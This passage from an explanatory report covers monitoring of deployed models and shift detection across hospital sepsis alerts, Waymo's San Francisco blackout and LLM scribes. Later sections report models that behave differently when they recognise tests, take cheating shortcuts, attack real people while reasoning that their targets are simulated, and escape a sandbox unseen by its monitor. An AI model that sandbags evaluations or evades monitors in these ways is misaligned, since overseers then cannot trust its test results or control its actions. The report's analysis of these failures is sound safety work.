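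*Detecting and Remediating Harmful Data Shifts*, the study of seven Toronto hospitals, used both kinds of test. The researchers first added random noise to patient records and swapped measurements to see which combination of methods best detected these changes. They chose a maximum mean discrepancy test on a classifier's outputs. They then moved a 14-day window through past records, one day at a time. They found no significant shift when they compared all pandemic patients with earlier ones, but the moving window showed one in April 2020, during the first wave and Ontario's first lockdown.

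A replay can also show which changes a monitor misses. Two of the Toronto hospitals had switched to a more sensitive test for troponin, a marker of heart damage, but the monitor detected no shift, perhaps because the new test didn't affect the model's outputs.

A report on a monitor should give its detection delay at a stated false alarm rate, because any monitor can detect a change quickly if it raises alarms often enough. The daily limit of 16 errors detects a rise to 15% sooner than a CUSUM tuned to one false alarm in 500 days, but only because it raises false alarms 20 times as often.

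Replays and injected changes do not cover breaks that nobody has seen or imagined, and they test only the monitor. The hospital still needs a drill to find out whether the person who receives the alarm on a Saturday evening knows what to do.

### What each response requires

A response will work only if the hospital has prepared it before the alarm.

| Response | What must be ready | How it can fail |
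|---|---|---|
| Abstain: withhold some scores | A display that distinguishes "no score" from a low score, and a default for unscored patients | Staff read a blank as reassurance |
| Pass the case to a person | Staff with enough time and information to decide, and a limit on how long a case may wait | Too many cases arrive together |
| Switch to a simpler safe rule | A checklist that doesn't depend on whatever has changed, and staff who have practised it | The checklist makes more errors than the faulty model |
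| Retrain | Labelled cases from the new conditions, and time to test the result | Conditions are still changing |
| Stop using the model | Someone on every shift with the authority to stop it, and a list of everything that uses its scores | Patients lose the correct scores too |

Abstaining makes sense when a fault affects a group that can be identified. If creatinine from one clinic arrives in the wrong units, the hospital can withhold that clinic's scores and keep the rest. Stopping the model makes more sense when the error rate has risen and nobody knows why. The plan should also state what evidence is needed to restart the model, because otherwise a temporary stop may last indefinitely.

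*The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence* recommends recalibrating a model when a disease becomes more or less common, retraining it on later data when a new treatment arrives, and possibly using different models at different times of year when the problem is seasonal. For a new disease, it recommends identifying the specific cause before choosing between retraining the model and shutting it down temporarily.

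Sometimes the model doesn't need retraining. In the *Supplement to “The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence”*, Finlayson, Subbaswamy and colleagues describe a model for predicting deaths in intensive care. It suddenly became much less accurate after the hospital replaced its record-keeping software, because the new program stored the same measurements slightly differently. The researchers fixed the problem by changing how they prepared the model's inputs.

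### Retraining too soon

The data available soon after a break are often poor material for retraining. One reason is that the training window may include data from before the break. Suppose 40% of patients with a fever used to have a bacterial infection, and a new virus lowers that share to 10%. If the hospital retrains a week later on the last 14 days, with equal numbers of fever patients from each week, the model learns a share of 25%, which is wrong for both weeks.

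Using only data from the week since the break avoids this but leaves few cases. The hospital checks the outcomes of 100 patients each day, and about 10 of them have sepsis, so a week provides about 70 cases. A common rule of thumb calls for at least ten cases of the outcome for each weight fitted. A model with one weight for each of 40 measurements would therefore need 400 cases, or about 40 days of checks. With fewer cases, the hospital could still adjust the overall level of the scores, which requires fitting only one number.

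The new conditions may also still be changing. In the 24 hospitals that Wong and colleagues studied, 9% of patients set off a sepsis alert each day in the week of the first Covid-19 case. Over the next five weeks, that share was 11%, 15%, 21%, 23% and 23%. A model retrained after two weeks would have learned from a patient mix that was out of date a fortnight later. *Susceptibility of AutoML mortality prediction algorithms to model drift*, which covers more than 109,000 cases at a German university hospital, notes that nobody could foresee at the start of the pandemic how far the data would change, so adjustments could only be made afterwards.

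Labels can change as well as patients. Finlayson and colleagues cite a study in which recorded cases of severe sepsis rose 2.8-fold almost immediately after new American payment codes for sepsis took effect, while the reported death rate among patients with sepsis fell. A model retrained on those records would have learned new billing habits as if they were a new pattern of disease.

In the Toronto study, by contrast, updating the model whenever the monitor detected a shift significantly improved its performance during the pandemic. The researchers tried updating on windows of the most recent 7 to 270 days of data, and on all data to date. However, they tuned the window and the alarm threshold on past records, and a hospital in March 2020 could not have tuned them for a pandemic that had barely begun.

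A cautious hospital could retrain the model early but wait before using it. Meanwhile, it would score each day's patients with the old model, the retrained model and the checklist, but show doctors only the scores from the one already in use. Once it had recorded enough outcomes, it could adopt the retrained model if that had made fewer errors than the other two.

### The San Francisco blackout

On 20 December 2025, a power failure affected nearly a third of San Francisco and disabled many traffic lights. Waymo, which runs driverless taxis there, reported in a filing with the California Public Utilities Commission that 829 of its cars drove in the affected area at some point between noon and 11 PM (Waymo, 2026).

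The cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop. Sometimes a car also asks a remote employee to confirm that it can cross safely, and waits for the answer. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world*, the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. The company had introduced the confirmation requests as a precaution early in its driverless service, and they had worked well in smaller outages.

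For the first few hours, they worked in this one too. Waymo detected dark signals from noon, and the cars had no notable trouble with them. At about 3 PM, Waymo began recalling some cars because its own depots had lost power. At about 5 PM, requests rose well above normal and answers began to take longer. Some cars waited at intersections and added to the congestion. At about 5:55 PM, Waymo suspended its service and sped up its efforts to park the cars or bring them back.

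Waymo counted 1,593 stops of two minutes or more in the affected area. In over 96% of them, the car eventually drove on by itself. In the rest, staff had to retrieve it. The count doesn't show how many cars got stuck at dark signals, because one car could account for several stops, and heavy traffic and other drivers caused some of them.

Each car that asked for help worked as intended. The weak point was the assumption that requests would arrive more or less independently. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) reports that about 70 remote assistance employees were on duty worldwide at any time in February 2026, for a fleet of 3,000 cars. One employee for 43 cars may be plenty on an ordinary day. But if each of the 829 cars in a blackout asked for help every ten minutes, and each request took a minute to answer, those cars alone would occupy 83 employees.

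The true workload of remote staff is unknown. Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* (2026) reports that seven companies, including Waymo, answered questions from Senator Ed Markey, but none disclosed how often remote staff intervene. Waymo had also withheld the number of stalled cars at first, and its representative cited trade secrets at a hearing in January, according to Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline*.

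The city published its own account in February, in the *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026). The agency identified 42 incidents involving driverless cars between 2 PM and midnight, compared with six on the previous Saturday. Most of the reports came between 6 and 8 PM, after Waymo had suspended its service, which ended new rides but did not clear the cars already in the road.

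City staff also had trouble reaching Waymo. Between about 3 and 8 PM, emergency dispatchers called its hotline 31 times and spent more than two and a half hours on the line. One call lasted 53 minutes, most of it on hold. A stopped car delayed an ambulance by 40 minutes, and another delayed a public transit vehicle by 41 minutes. SFMTA acknowledges that its records can't fully separate the effects of the cars from those of the blackout. It also believes many incidents are missing from the records, because staff had more urgent work than filling in reports.

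Some warnings came well before 5 PM. At about 2:20 PM, firefighters arriving at the substation where the outage began had to move a Waymo car that was blocking traffic. The hotline had also failed before. SFMTA reports that on 8 June 2025, dispatchers made five calls over several hours without an effective response, until the mayor texted the company. A drill based on that day might have revealed the problem six months before the blackout.

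Waymo's main remedy was an alert that now warns staff when the total number of requests about dark signals suddenly increases, so that they can act sooner. Suppose the company normally receives 20 such requests every ten minutes. If they arrived independently, a limit of 40 would raise a false alarm about once every four months, and if the rate tripled, requests would almost certainly reach the limit within ten minutes. Real requests cluster, so the company would have to set the limit from past data, but even a much higher limit could give staff more time to act than they had on 20 December.

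An alert doesn't add people to the remote team, so Waymo also added a way to mark a region as blacked out, which gives the cars more context and reduces the number of confirmations they request. The hotline needed a separate fix, and new state rules, announced in California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit*, require companies to respond to calls from first responders within 30 seconds. SFMTA has asked regulators to also require companies to test their emergency plans with city agencies, in tabletop exercises and, where an agency requests it, on the road.

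These measures were designed for blackouts, but flooding caused the next problem. In November 2026, Waymo paused its service after several cars caused traffic jams on flooded streets (Campbell, 2026, *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck*). Days later, it paused service again, this time before a forecast storm arrived (ABC News, 2026, *Waymo pausing service in San Francisco Bay Area*).

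### The sepsis alerts at Michigan

At the University of Michigan, nurses noticed the change. Karandeep Singh, who heads the hospital's committee on clinical AI, says in the university's *Study of 24 U.S. hospitals shows onset of COVID-19 led to spike* that they reported a rise in sepsis alerts to levels that "felt untenable". The committee switched the alerts off in April 2020. Wong and colleagues report that this was between three and four weeks after the hospital admitted its first Covid-19 patient. In San Francisco, the equivalent delay, from the surge in requests to the suspension of service, was about 55 minutes.

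A simple count of alerts might have raised an alarm somewhat sooner than the nurses did. Before the first Covid-19 case, the 24 hospitals together had between 863 and 983 alerts a day in every week that Wong and colleagues recorded. The count was still 911 in the week that began seven days after the first case, then rose to 1,042 and 1,363 in the next two weeks. A limit of 1,000 alerts a day would have raised an alarm about a week before Michigan's pause. This estimate uses hindsight and combined figures for all the hospitals, so the gain at Michigan alone could have been larger or smaller.

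The share of patients with an alert would have been an earlier signal. It reached 10.6% in the second week, higher than at any point in the previous two months. But by then the number of patients had changed and the number of alerts had not. An alarm then would have correctly indicated the change in patients but falsely suggested a change in workload, so the committee would have needed to know which of the two its limit was meant to detect.

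Michigan's low alert threshold left little room for a surge. The model gives a score from 0 to 100 for the chance of sepsis within six hours, and Michigan alerted its staff at 6. If the score were an accurate probability, that threshold would suit a hospital willing to accept about 16 false alerts to catch one case. *From Algorithm to Bedside* cites a test at a large academic hospital in which the model was much less accurate. It had an AUROC of 0.63, missed two thirds of patients with sepsis and raised alerts in 18% of all hospital stays. If 7% of stays involved sepsis, only about one alert in eight would have been for a patient who had it.

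Nurses can notice problems that nobody thought to measure, and can do so without labels. *The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence* recommends that hospitals make reports of these problems easy to file and tell the person who filed one what came of it. However, nurses can notice too many alerts much more easily than too few. If Covid-19 had made the model miss more cases instead, nurses would have seen fewer alerts, and the hospital might have learned of the problem only by checking the outcomes of patients who had never set off an alert.

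## Monitoring language models and the tests made of them

Suppose the example hospital also buys an AI scribe, a language model that drafts the doctor's note from a recording of the consultation. The risk model uses the same 40 measurements for every patient, so the hospital can chart each measurement, but consultations and notes are free text with no fixed measurements to chart. The hospital doesn't know what data the supplier trained the scribe on, so it can't compare new consultations with that data. The supplier may also change the model without telling anyone.

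Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026), in *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, cite faults in Anthropic's infrastructure that made its model Claude give worse answers in 2025. The faults took weeks to detect, although at their peak they affected 16% of requests to one version, Claude Sonnet 4. Suppliers often sell access to a numbered version, which suggests that the model will stay the same. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) points out that developers rely on the model not changing, as do regulators who assess it once and assume that the supplier will keep serving it.

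The hospital can still collect its own reference data, such as notes from a month when doctors were satisfied with the drafts. It must then decide what to compare.

### Watching for one change or for any change

A statistical test needs numbers, and there are two common ways to get them from text. A neural network can convert each note into an *embedding*, a list of numbers that is similar for texts with similar meanings. Alternatively, a second language model can answer a fixed question about each note, such as whether it mentions a medication.

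Zhou and colleagues describe a trade-off in which a monitor designed to detect one particular change does so quickly but may miss all others, while a monitor designed to detect any change takes longer to detect each one. Suppose each note is represented by 384 independent numbers, and an update shifts only one of them. A test on any one of the other 383 would never detect the shift. A test that adds up the deviations in all 384 could detect it, but by a rough calculation would need about nine times as many notes as a test on the shifted number alone, because of chance variation in the other 383.

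Most methods require the analyst to choose what to measure before monitoring starts. If the analyst searched the data for the largest difference and then tested it on the same data, chance variation would often look like a real change.

### A monitor that revises its guess

Zhou and colleagues avoid this problem with a version of the e-detectors described earlier. Before each new note arrives, their monitor takes three steps:

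1. It looks for the date that best separates the earlier notes from the later ones, as a guess at when a change happened.
2. It trains a domain classifier on the notes from before and after that date. The classifier gives any note a score f between 0 and 1, which is higher for notes that resemble the later ones.
3. It bets that the next note will score higher than the average note in a *calibration set*, a sample from before monitoring began.

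When the new note X arrives, the total wealth M changes according to

Mₙ = (1 + Mₙ₋₁) · (1 + 0.5 · rₙ), where rₙ = fₙ(Xₙ) − average of fₙ over the calibration set.

If the calibration notes average 0.40, the bet multiplies the wealth by 1.25 when a new note scores 0.90 and by 0.90 when it scores 0.20. The monitor raises an alarm when the wealth reaches a threshold equal to the chosen average run length, such as 1,000 for a run length of 1,000 notes.

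The monitor can change its classifier as often as necessary, provided it chooses the classifier for each note before that note arrives. If nothing has changed, the new note comes from the same distribution as the calibration notes. Its expected score is the same as theirs under any classifier, so the bet is fair. A poorly chosen classifier delays detection but doesn't cause extra false alarms. The classifier must not train on the calibration notes, because it could learn to give them low scores, and ordinary new notes would then look like evidence of a change.

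The calibration average is an estimate, so the guarantee on false alarms is asymptotic, as in the method of Chu, Stinchcombe and White. Zhou and colleagues simulated unchanged data with calibration sets of 10, 30, 100 and 1,000 cases. The average run length exceeded its target in nearly every setting, but fell short with 10 cases and a target of 10,000. With 30 cases and a target of 300, false alarms came at about the same times as for a detector given the exact average, so they used 30 cases in all their experiments. But these results are averages over many simulated sets, and a hospital has only one calibration set, which may be unusual.

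### Restaurant reviews, birds and doctors' notes

Zhou and colleagues compared several versions of the monitor. One trains its classifier on embeddings. Another uses named concepts. A language model lists key phrases from each text, software groups the phrases into topics, and the language model turns the topics that have changed most into yes-or-no questions. The language model then answers those questions for every text, and the classifier uses the answers. A third version, the ensemble, averages the wealth of the first two. The study also included monitors that always measure the same thing.

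The first test used restaurant reviews, and the share that mentioned ambiance rose from 52% to 88% after the change. The concept monitor was the fastest of the realistic methods, followed by the ensemble. The concept monitor was only slightly slower than an idealised monitor that was given the shift in the embeddings in advance. It typically arrived at a question such as "Does the review mention ambiance or atmosphere of the restaurant?" By the formula for CUSUM's delay, a monitor that used exactly the right question from the start would need about 23 reviews to detect this change at a run length of 1,000.

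One of the fixed monitors also measured ambiance, but it was slow to detect the change. It measured how closely each embedding matched the difference between two written descriptions, one of a typical review and one of a review that comments on ambiance. Knowing what will change is therefore not enough if the monitor measures it poorly.

In one version of the second test, the share of bird photographs showing a yellow bill rose from 17% to 64%. In the other, the share showing a white crown rose from 30% to 95%. The ensemble detected the change fastest in both versions, followed by the concept monitor. For white crowns, every adaptive monitor was much faster than the fixed ones. The concept monitor sometimes learned to detect the opposite feature, a dark head, which works equally well.

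The third test used an AI scribe at the University of California, San Francisco. Its supplier updated the model on 25 February 2026 and disclosed little beyond the date. The researchers took 300 rheumatology notes from the 60 days before the update and 190 from the 60 days after. For each note, they recorded how the doctor had edited the scribe's draft.

All the adaptive monitors again detected the change much sooner than the fixed ones, but this time the embedding monitor and the ensemble beat the concept monitor. The update had shortened the drafts and changed their whole structure. Embeddings register a broad change like this quickly, while each of the concept monitor's few yes-or-no questions captures only part of it. The concept monitor works best when a change affects one or two things that people have names for.

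The concept monitor still helped explain the change. Over repeated runs it produced 72 questions, 46 of them about unneeded content. On average, the answer to those 46 was yes for 79% of notes before the update and 60% after. The team that runs the scribe found these questions more useful for deciding what to do than an alarm from embeddings alone.

In this case the alarm indicated an improvement, because many of the rheumatologists said the new drafts were better organised and contained less unnecessary material. The edits alone couldn't have shown this, because doctors who had come to trust the scribe too much would also delete less. Every run drew on the same 490 notes, so the evidence is limited to one update in one department.

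The concept monitor cost a median of $13.59 for each run on up to 250 doctors' notes, or about five cents a note. It also relies on a language model to answer its questions in the same way throughout, and Zhou and colleagues warn that the model's supplier might replace it without notice. An alarm could then come from a change in the monitor rather than in the scribe.

### Detecting a silent update

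A change in the hospital's notes could come from the patients, the doctors or the scribe. To test a language model alone, a user can send it the same inputs again and compare the answers. But its answers are partly random, so they vary even when nothing has changed, and thorough comparisons take many paid requests.

Chauvin and colleagues found a cheap way to do this. A language model writes one *token* (a word or part of a word) at a time. It gives every possible token a logit z and picks token i with probability

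pᵢ = exp(zᵢ/T) / Σ exp(zⱼ/T),

where T is the *temperature*, a setting that many services let the user choose. At a low temperature, the model almost always picks the token with the highest logit. But if two tokens tie for the highest, it picks each about half the time, and a tiny change in the model breaks the tie.

Suppose only two tokens are plausible and an update raises the logit of the first by 0.05. The table shows how often the model outputs that token before and after the update.

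| Logits before the update | Temperature 1 | Temperature 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| Tied | 50% → 51.2% | 50% → 99.3% |
| First token ahead by 1 | 73.1% → 74.1% | 100% → 100% |

A small update to a language model is obvious only when the temperature is low and the input leaves the top tokens tied. Chauvin and colleagues prove that, as the temperature approaches zero, the signal from such an update vanishes if one token is ahead but grows without limit relative to the noise if the top tokens tie. This growth occurs for almost every direction in which the model's weights could change.

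To find prompts with a tie for the most likely first token, the method sends short random prompts three times each at temperature zero and keeps those that produce more than one first token. In theory, exact ties should almost never occur, but rounding and small irregularities in the computation make them fairly common. The method then samples five of these prompts 50 times each as a reference. Each later check samples the same five prompts three times each and measures how far the answers have moved from the reference.

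An unchanged model can look changed by chance. If a check samples one token three times for each of five prompts, and the model is equally likely to give either of two tokens, the three samples for a given prompt will match a quarter of the time. They will match for all five prompts in about one check in 1,000. A user who checked every hour and treated that pattern as an alarm would get eight or nine false alarms a year. Requiring the pattern in two consecutive checks would make false alarms rarer than once a century.

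The researchers tested the method on nine open models that they had altered by further training, by deleting weights or by adding noise. Hourly checks cost $2.20 a year and separated altered models from unaltered ones with an AUROC of 0.9. The next-best method that used only the models' answers reached 0.61 at that cost, and needed $67 a year to reach 0.88. For models altered by a single step of training, the first method's AUROC was 0.87. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* describes a method that can also detect a single step of training, but it needs the tokens' probabilities, which only some services disclose.

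They also checked 53 commercial services once a day for 23 days and found lasting changes in eight. The public change log of one supplier, Together AI, confirms one of these changes, in which the company redirected requests for one Mistral model to an entirely different model. Two others may reflect a similar replacement, and the rest have no confirmed cause. The researchers looked only at cheap services. The method also doesn't work everywhere, since in a wider search they found usable prompts for 78% of 131 services.

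A supplier that moves its model to new hardware might set off this kind of test without making the answers worse. The example hospital may not be able to use the test, because its scribe accepts recordings rather than short prompts. The hospital could instead keep a few recorded consultations, run them through the scribe every week and have a doctor compare the drafts whenever they change noticeably.

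### A safety test is a prediction

Before releasing a language model, developers and outside institutes often run *safety evaluations*, in which they put the model in prepared scenarios and count how often it does something harmful. They use this test rate to predict how the model will behave in real use. The prediction can become invalid if the developer updates the model without announcing it, or if the model can distinguish tests from real use.

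cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, distinguishes two properties. *Evaluation awareness* is a model's ability to recognise that it is being tested. *Evaluation invariance* is the extent to which it behaves the same whether or not it believes this. Awareness does no harm to the prediction if the model is also invariant.

Suppose a model takes a forbidden shortcut in 2% of the tasks it classifies as tests and in 20% of other tasks. If it classifies 90% of evaluation runs as tests, the measured shortcut rate will be 0.9 × 2% + 0.1 × 20%, or 3.8%. If it classifies only 10% of real tasks as tests, the rate in use will be 18.2%. This resembles covariate shift, because the shortcut rate for each classification stays the same while the frequency of the classifications changes. In principle an evaluator could correct for this by reweighting, but they would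 need to know how the model classified each run and how often it classifies tasks as tests in use.

In December 2026 the UK AI Security Institute, a government research body, published new findings in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026). According to 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the findings, in 96% of runs in one pre-release test, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated. Google's Gemini 4 Argon wrote in its reasoning that the evaluators were reading it. The accompanying technical report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), concludes that many of the properties that make models possible to monitor are weakening, some faster than expected.

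The 96% figure comes from one test of Mythos 5.2, and there is no matching figure for real use. If 96% of real tasks also led the model to raise the question of whether it was being tested, the question wouldn't distinguish tests from use. The figure also doesn't show that the model concluded it was being tested or behaved differently as a result. It does mean that evaluators can't assume a model takes their scenarios for real work. AISI has said it can't rule out that earlier models behaved differently because they were aware of being evaluated.

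Some evidence suggests that models act differently when they are aware of being tested. cheema reports that in Anthropic's own audit of Mythos 5.2, an automated judge reviewed signs of the model's internal state and found that awareness of a test had shaped a concrete choice in 43% of transcripts, compared with 36% for the company's Opus 5.5. cheema objects that Anthropic gave little or no indication of whether those choices made the model look safer, or by how much. Without that information, readers can't tell how far to adjust the audit's other results.

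*Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports a small experiment in which two Anthropic models faced a task that tempted them to cheat, with and without an opening line explaining that the environment measured agents' behaviour. With the line, Fable 5.2 took a shortcut in 7% of runs, down from 34% without it. The rate for the earlier Fable 5.1 barely changed, from 57% to 53%. An evaluation that included such a line would have understated Fable 5.2's cheating on this task by a factor of about five. The result covers a single task, and peralice calls it very tentative. The model may also have taken the line as a hint about what the user wanted.

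A model's belief that it is in a test can also make its behaviour worse. During a cybersecurity evaluation at AISI in July 2026, Anthropic's Mythos 5 attempted an attack on real people who had nothing to do with the task. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, replicated the situation in simulation. The model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. It also often attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. Järviniemi and colleagues recommend treating harmful behaviour in a test as important evidence even when the model's reasoning describes the situation as simulated. An evaluator who dismissed such behaviour might miss a model that makes the same mistake in use.

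Good behaviour in a test is harder to interpret when the model may know it is being tested. Apollo Research (2026), a safety laboratory, warns that a model capable of both deception and evaluation awareness could appear harmless in tests and act differently once in use. Looking only at runs without signs of awareness leaves little data. Suppose an evaluator runs 1,000 tests, and in 960 of them the model writes that it might be under evaluation. If the other 40 contain no harmful behaviour, the true rate in such runs could be as high as 7%, at the 95% confidence level. If all 1,000 runs counted and none contained harmful behaviour, the limit would be 0.3%. The model may also have been aware in some of the 40 without writing it down.

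Apollo Research therefore wants outside evaluators to have access to models' internals, so that they can look for awareness that the models don't put in writing and test how changing internal activity affects behaviour. A developer can also compare the rates in its tests with those in a sample of real use, much as the hospital checks 100 outcomes a day.

### Safety classifiers that leave their regime

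Developers often add a *safety classifier*, a separate model that reads requests or answers and flags the harmful ones. They can also use a *probe*, a small classifier that reads the language model's internal activity. Both are fitted to examples, so they too can leave the conditions they were fitted under.

*False Sense of Security* (2025) tested probes that detect malicious requests. Their accuracy was above 98% on new examples from the training datasets but fell by 15 to 99 percentage points on other datasets, which suggests that the probes had learned superficial patterns instead of what makes a request harmful. *Writerslogic at PAN 2026* (2026), an account of a competition entry, reports a similar fall for a safety classifier, from a score of 0.834 on validation data to 0.448 on the competition's test data. The entry scored higher, at 0.640, when it split the problem into two simpler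 questions: whether the request was harmful and whether the model had refused it.

A more realistic test holds out whole datasets from training instead of a random share of each one. *When Benchmarks Lie* (2026) used this method and found that the usual test had overstated the performance of one kind of probe by about 8 percentage points. The held-out datasets should resemble the conditions of use. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) reports that probes perform poorly on long inputs and on conversations with many turns, so a test on short single requests may overstate their performance.

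*Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers* proposes that developers monitor a classifier's scores for a shift while it is in use. After an alarm, the proposed system tries to restore reliability by reweighting its earlier data and withholding uncertain verdicts, but this often failed in the paper's tests. Having people label recent cases is therefore a better response to an alarm than relying on an automatic correction.

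The models being monitored also change. AISI asked models to try to leave a simulated *sandbox*, an environment that restricts what they can do, while a monitor checked only their actions. 凤凰网 reports that in the least protected sandbox, 45% of the attempts Mythos 5.2 made succeeded without an alarm, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. Mythos 5.2 refused to try in 64% of runs, so undetected escapes made up about 16% of all its runs. This was a pre-release version without its usual safeguards, and the monitor still caught nearly all the attempts that required the most complex actions. But a developer who had tested the monitor only on the earlier models would have expected it to miss a much smaller share of attempts.

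## When a tripwire can replace a prediction

The example hospital can't predict whether a new virus will upset its sepsis model next winter, but it may not need to. Suppose such a virus would raise the error rate from 10% to 30%, which adds 100 wrong scores a day, or 12,000 over a 120-day winter. Nurses could prevent these extra errors by screening every patient by hand, which takes 25 hours a day, or 3,000 hours over the winter. If the hospital again counts a wrong score as one hour of staff time, and the virus arrives with probability p, its choices compare like this:

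| Plan | Expected cost in hours |
|---|---|
| Screen by hand all winter | 3,000 |
| Do nothing | 12,000p |
| Practise the checklist now, watch the error count and screen only after an alarm | 100 + 3,200p |

The last plan takes 100 hours of practice, plus 200 hours of harm if the virus comes and the staff take two days to notice and respond. It has the lowest expected total of hours for any probability p between about 1% and 91%. False alarms would narrow that range a little, but the hospital could still choose well with only a vague idea of p.

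*Adapt or Perish* (Walker, 2015) makes the same case for public policy. Planners often optimise for a single most likely future, and the resulting plan can perform badly if the actual future differs even slightly. The paper is concerned with *deep uncertainty*, in which analysts don't know the right model, the probabilities or the value of the outcomes, or the parties to a decision can't agree on them. As in assumption-based planning, planners look for ways their plan could fail and choose signposts. They act immediately against the likely failures and prepare responses to the uncertain ones in advance, including any engineering designs and funding.

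Walker compares this with three alternatives. Planning for the worst case is expensive and may still leave out the surprise that happens. Planning to recover quickly means accepting the harm first. A fixed plan that works tolerably in many futures suits cases where planners can list the plausible futures but not their probabilities. When they can't list the futures either, Walker prefers a plan that changes. In support, Walker lists places that have adopted this approach, such as the Netherlands and the Thames estuary, but adoption isn't evidence that the plans turned out better.

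### Four conditions

The hospital's calculation relied on assumptions that often fail. A tripwire can replace a prediction only if all of these hold:

- The change shows in a quantity that someone measures before it does serious harm.
- The signal stands out from chance variation while there is still time to act.
- The response takes effect in the time that remains.
- People can bear the harm that occurs before then.

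A hospital that watches only its model's inputs may not meet the condition on measurement, as the example of two worlds with identical inputs showed. Sudden changes are also a problem because, as Haasnoot and colleagues note, they are less likely to give a signal beforehand. The condition on the response was not met in San Francisco, where Waymo's cars recognised the dark traffic lights but its remote staff could not answer all the cars in time.

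Chance variation can hide a trend for decades. Haasnoot and colleagues simulated Dutch weather under a scenario with 4°C of warming by 2100. In half of the simulated series, a test at the 5% level detected a trend in the yearly rainfall deficit between about 2025 and 2035. A trend in the rivers' average summer flow became detectable only around 2035 to 2045. The researchers suggest using that flow as one signal for flood defences as well, because changes in extreme floods are even harder to detect. If construction starts at that signal and takes 20 to 30 years, the new defences will be ready between 2055 and 2075. Planners can't tell whether that is soon enough without estimating when the existing defences will become inadequate.

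Requiring less evidence for less expensive actions can save time. Haasnoot and colleagues suggest that a p-value of up to 25% could justify research and preparation, while a large investment might require less than 5%. This doesn't help when even the preparation takes too long. They acknowledge that waiting for a signal can be too risky for flood measures with a long lead time, because the consequences of acting late are so large.

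### A threshold needs a growth forecast

Suppose a quantity doubles every four months, and a tripwire is set at a quarter of the level at which the quantity does serious harm. The quantity takes two doublings, or eight months, to rise from the tripwire to the harmful level. If people check every six months, and the quantity crosses the tripwire just after a check, they will have only two months left to respond when they discover the crossing at the next check.

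If the quantity doubles every two months instead, it goes from the threshold to the harmful level in four months, so the harm can begin two months before the next check.

In general, a quantity with doubling time T takes T · log₂(H/θ) to rise from a threshold θ to a harmful level H. That time has to cover the interval between checks, c, and the time the response needs, L. The threshold must therefore satisfy

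θ ≤ H · 2^(−(c + L)/T).

For a response that takes four months, the highest safe threshold, as a share of the harmful level, is:

| Doubling time | Checks every six months | Checks every month |
|---|---|---|
| 2 months | 3% | 18% |
| 4 months | 18% | 42% |
| 8 months | 42% | 65% |

Choosing a threshold from this table requires an estimate of how fast the quantity might grow. A planner who expects a doubling time of four months and checks twice a year would set the threshold at 18%. If the true doubling time is two months, the quantity reaches the harmful level five months after crossing the threshold, possibly before the next check.

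A forecaster still needs to know less to set a tripwire than to make a dated prediction. Suppose the quantity is now at a sixty-fourth of the harmful level, and its doubling time could be anything from two to eight months. It will reach that level in one to four years, a range too wide for planning. The planner needs only the shortest plausible doubling time to set a tripwire.

This caution can trigger the alarm early. With checks every six months, a planner who wants to be safe against a two-month doubling time has to set the threshold at 3%. If the doubling time turns out to be eight months, the quantity will cross that threshold more than three years before it becomes harmful. So it makes sense to attach a minor response to a low threshold and a major one to a higher threshold. At 3%, for example, the planner could start checking every month, which would soon show how fast the quantity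 is growing. If the quantity has already passed 18% at the first alarm, the major response should start at once.

### Faster-rising seas and stronger storms

The Afsluitdijk is a 32-kilometre dam that protects the centre of the Netherlands from the Wadden Sea. Dutch law requires that it fail no more than once in 10,000 years. A 2019 study examined whether the government could learn from monitoring, around 2050, that the renovated dam needs to be higher. In the study, the dam would be raised once its failure risk reached 1 in 5,000 years, which faster sea level rise or stronger storms could cause.

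One candidate signpost was the rate of sea-level rise over the last ten years. It would detect a dangerous acceleration with very little uncertainty. But if storms became stronger while the sea kept rising at its present rate, the signpost would barely change, and the government would get no warning. Relying on it therefore still requires predicting that storms won't change.

Another signpost, the highest water level of each year averaged over 20 years, responds to both causes. The difficulty is that yearly maximums vary a lot by chance. In the study's storm model, the frequency of extreme surges falls by a factor of e (about 2.7) for every 39 centimetres of height. Surges therefore need to become only 39 × ln 2, or 27 centimetres, higher to double the risk of failure. The 20-year average has a standard deviation of about 11 centimetres. Treating it as normally distributed gives these rough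 probabilities for stronger storms:

| Threshold above today's average | False signal if nothing has changed | Missed signal if the risk has doubled |
|---|---|---|
| 5 cm | 33% | 2% |
| 10 cm | 19% | 6% |
| 14 cm | 11% | 12% |
| 20 cm | 4% | 26% |

According to the study, some thresholds keep both errors low enough. Raising the dam needlessly would cost an estimated 380 million euros, and failing to raise it would cost 320 million. Because these costs are so similar, a conventional test that controls only false signals would make little sense.

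The study also considered the opposite case, in which the risk turns out to be lower than expected and the government can replace part of the dam with a more natural shore. This would become possible at a risk of 1 in 12,000 years. Surges would have to be only 7 centimetres lower, which is less than the standard deviation of the signpost. By the same rough calculation, a threshold halfway between the two levels would give each kind of error a probability of about 37%. Adding records from four neighbouring stations would reduce this to about 24% if the stations were independent, but the real improvement would be smaller because one storm can raise the water at all of them.

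Where no threshold keeps both errors low, the study advises finding a better signpost or adding fixed, robust measures to the plan. For a flood defence, that might mean building the dam high enough from the start, which has the same effect as setting a threshold so low that it always triggers action.

These error rates come from the study's model, in which the whole distribution of surges can move up or down but not widen. If the most extreme storms grew faster than ordinary ones, the yearly maximums would give less warning than the table suggests.

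### Landslide alarms at Preonzo and Veslemannen

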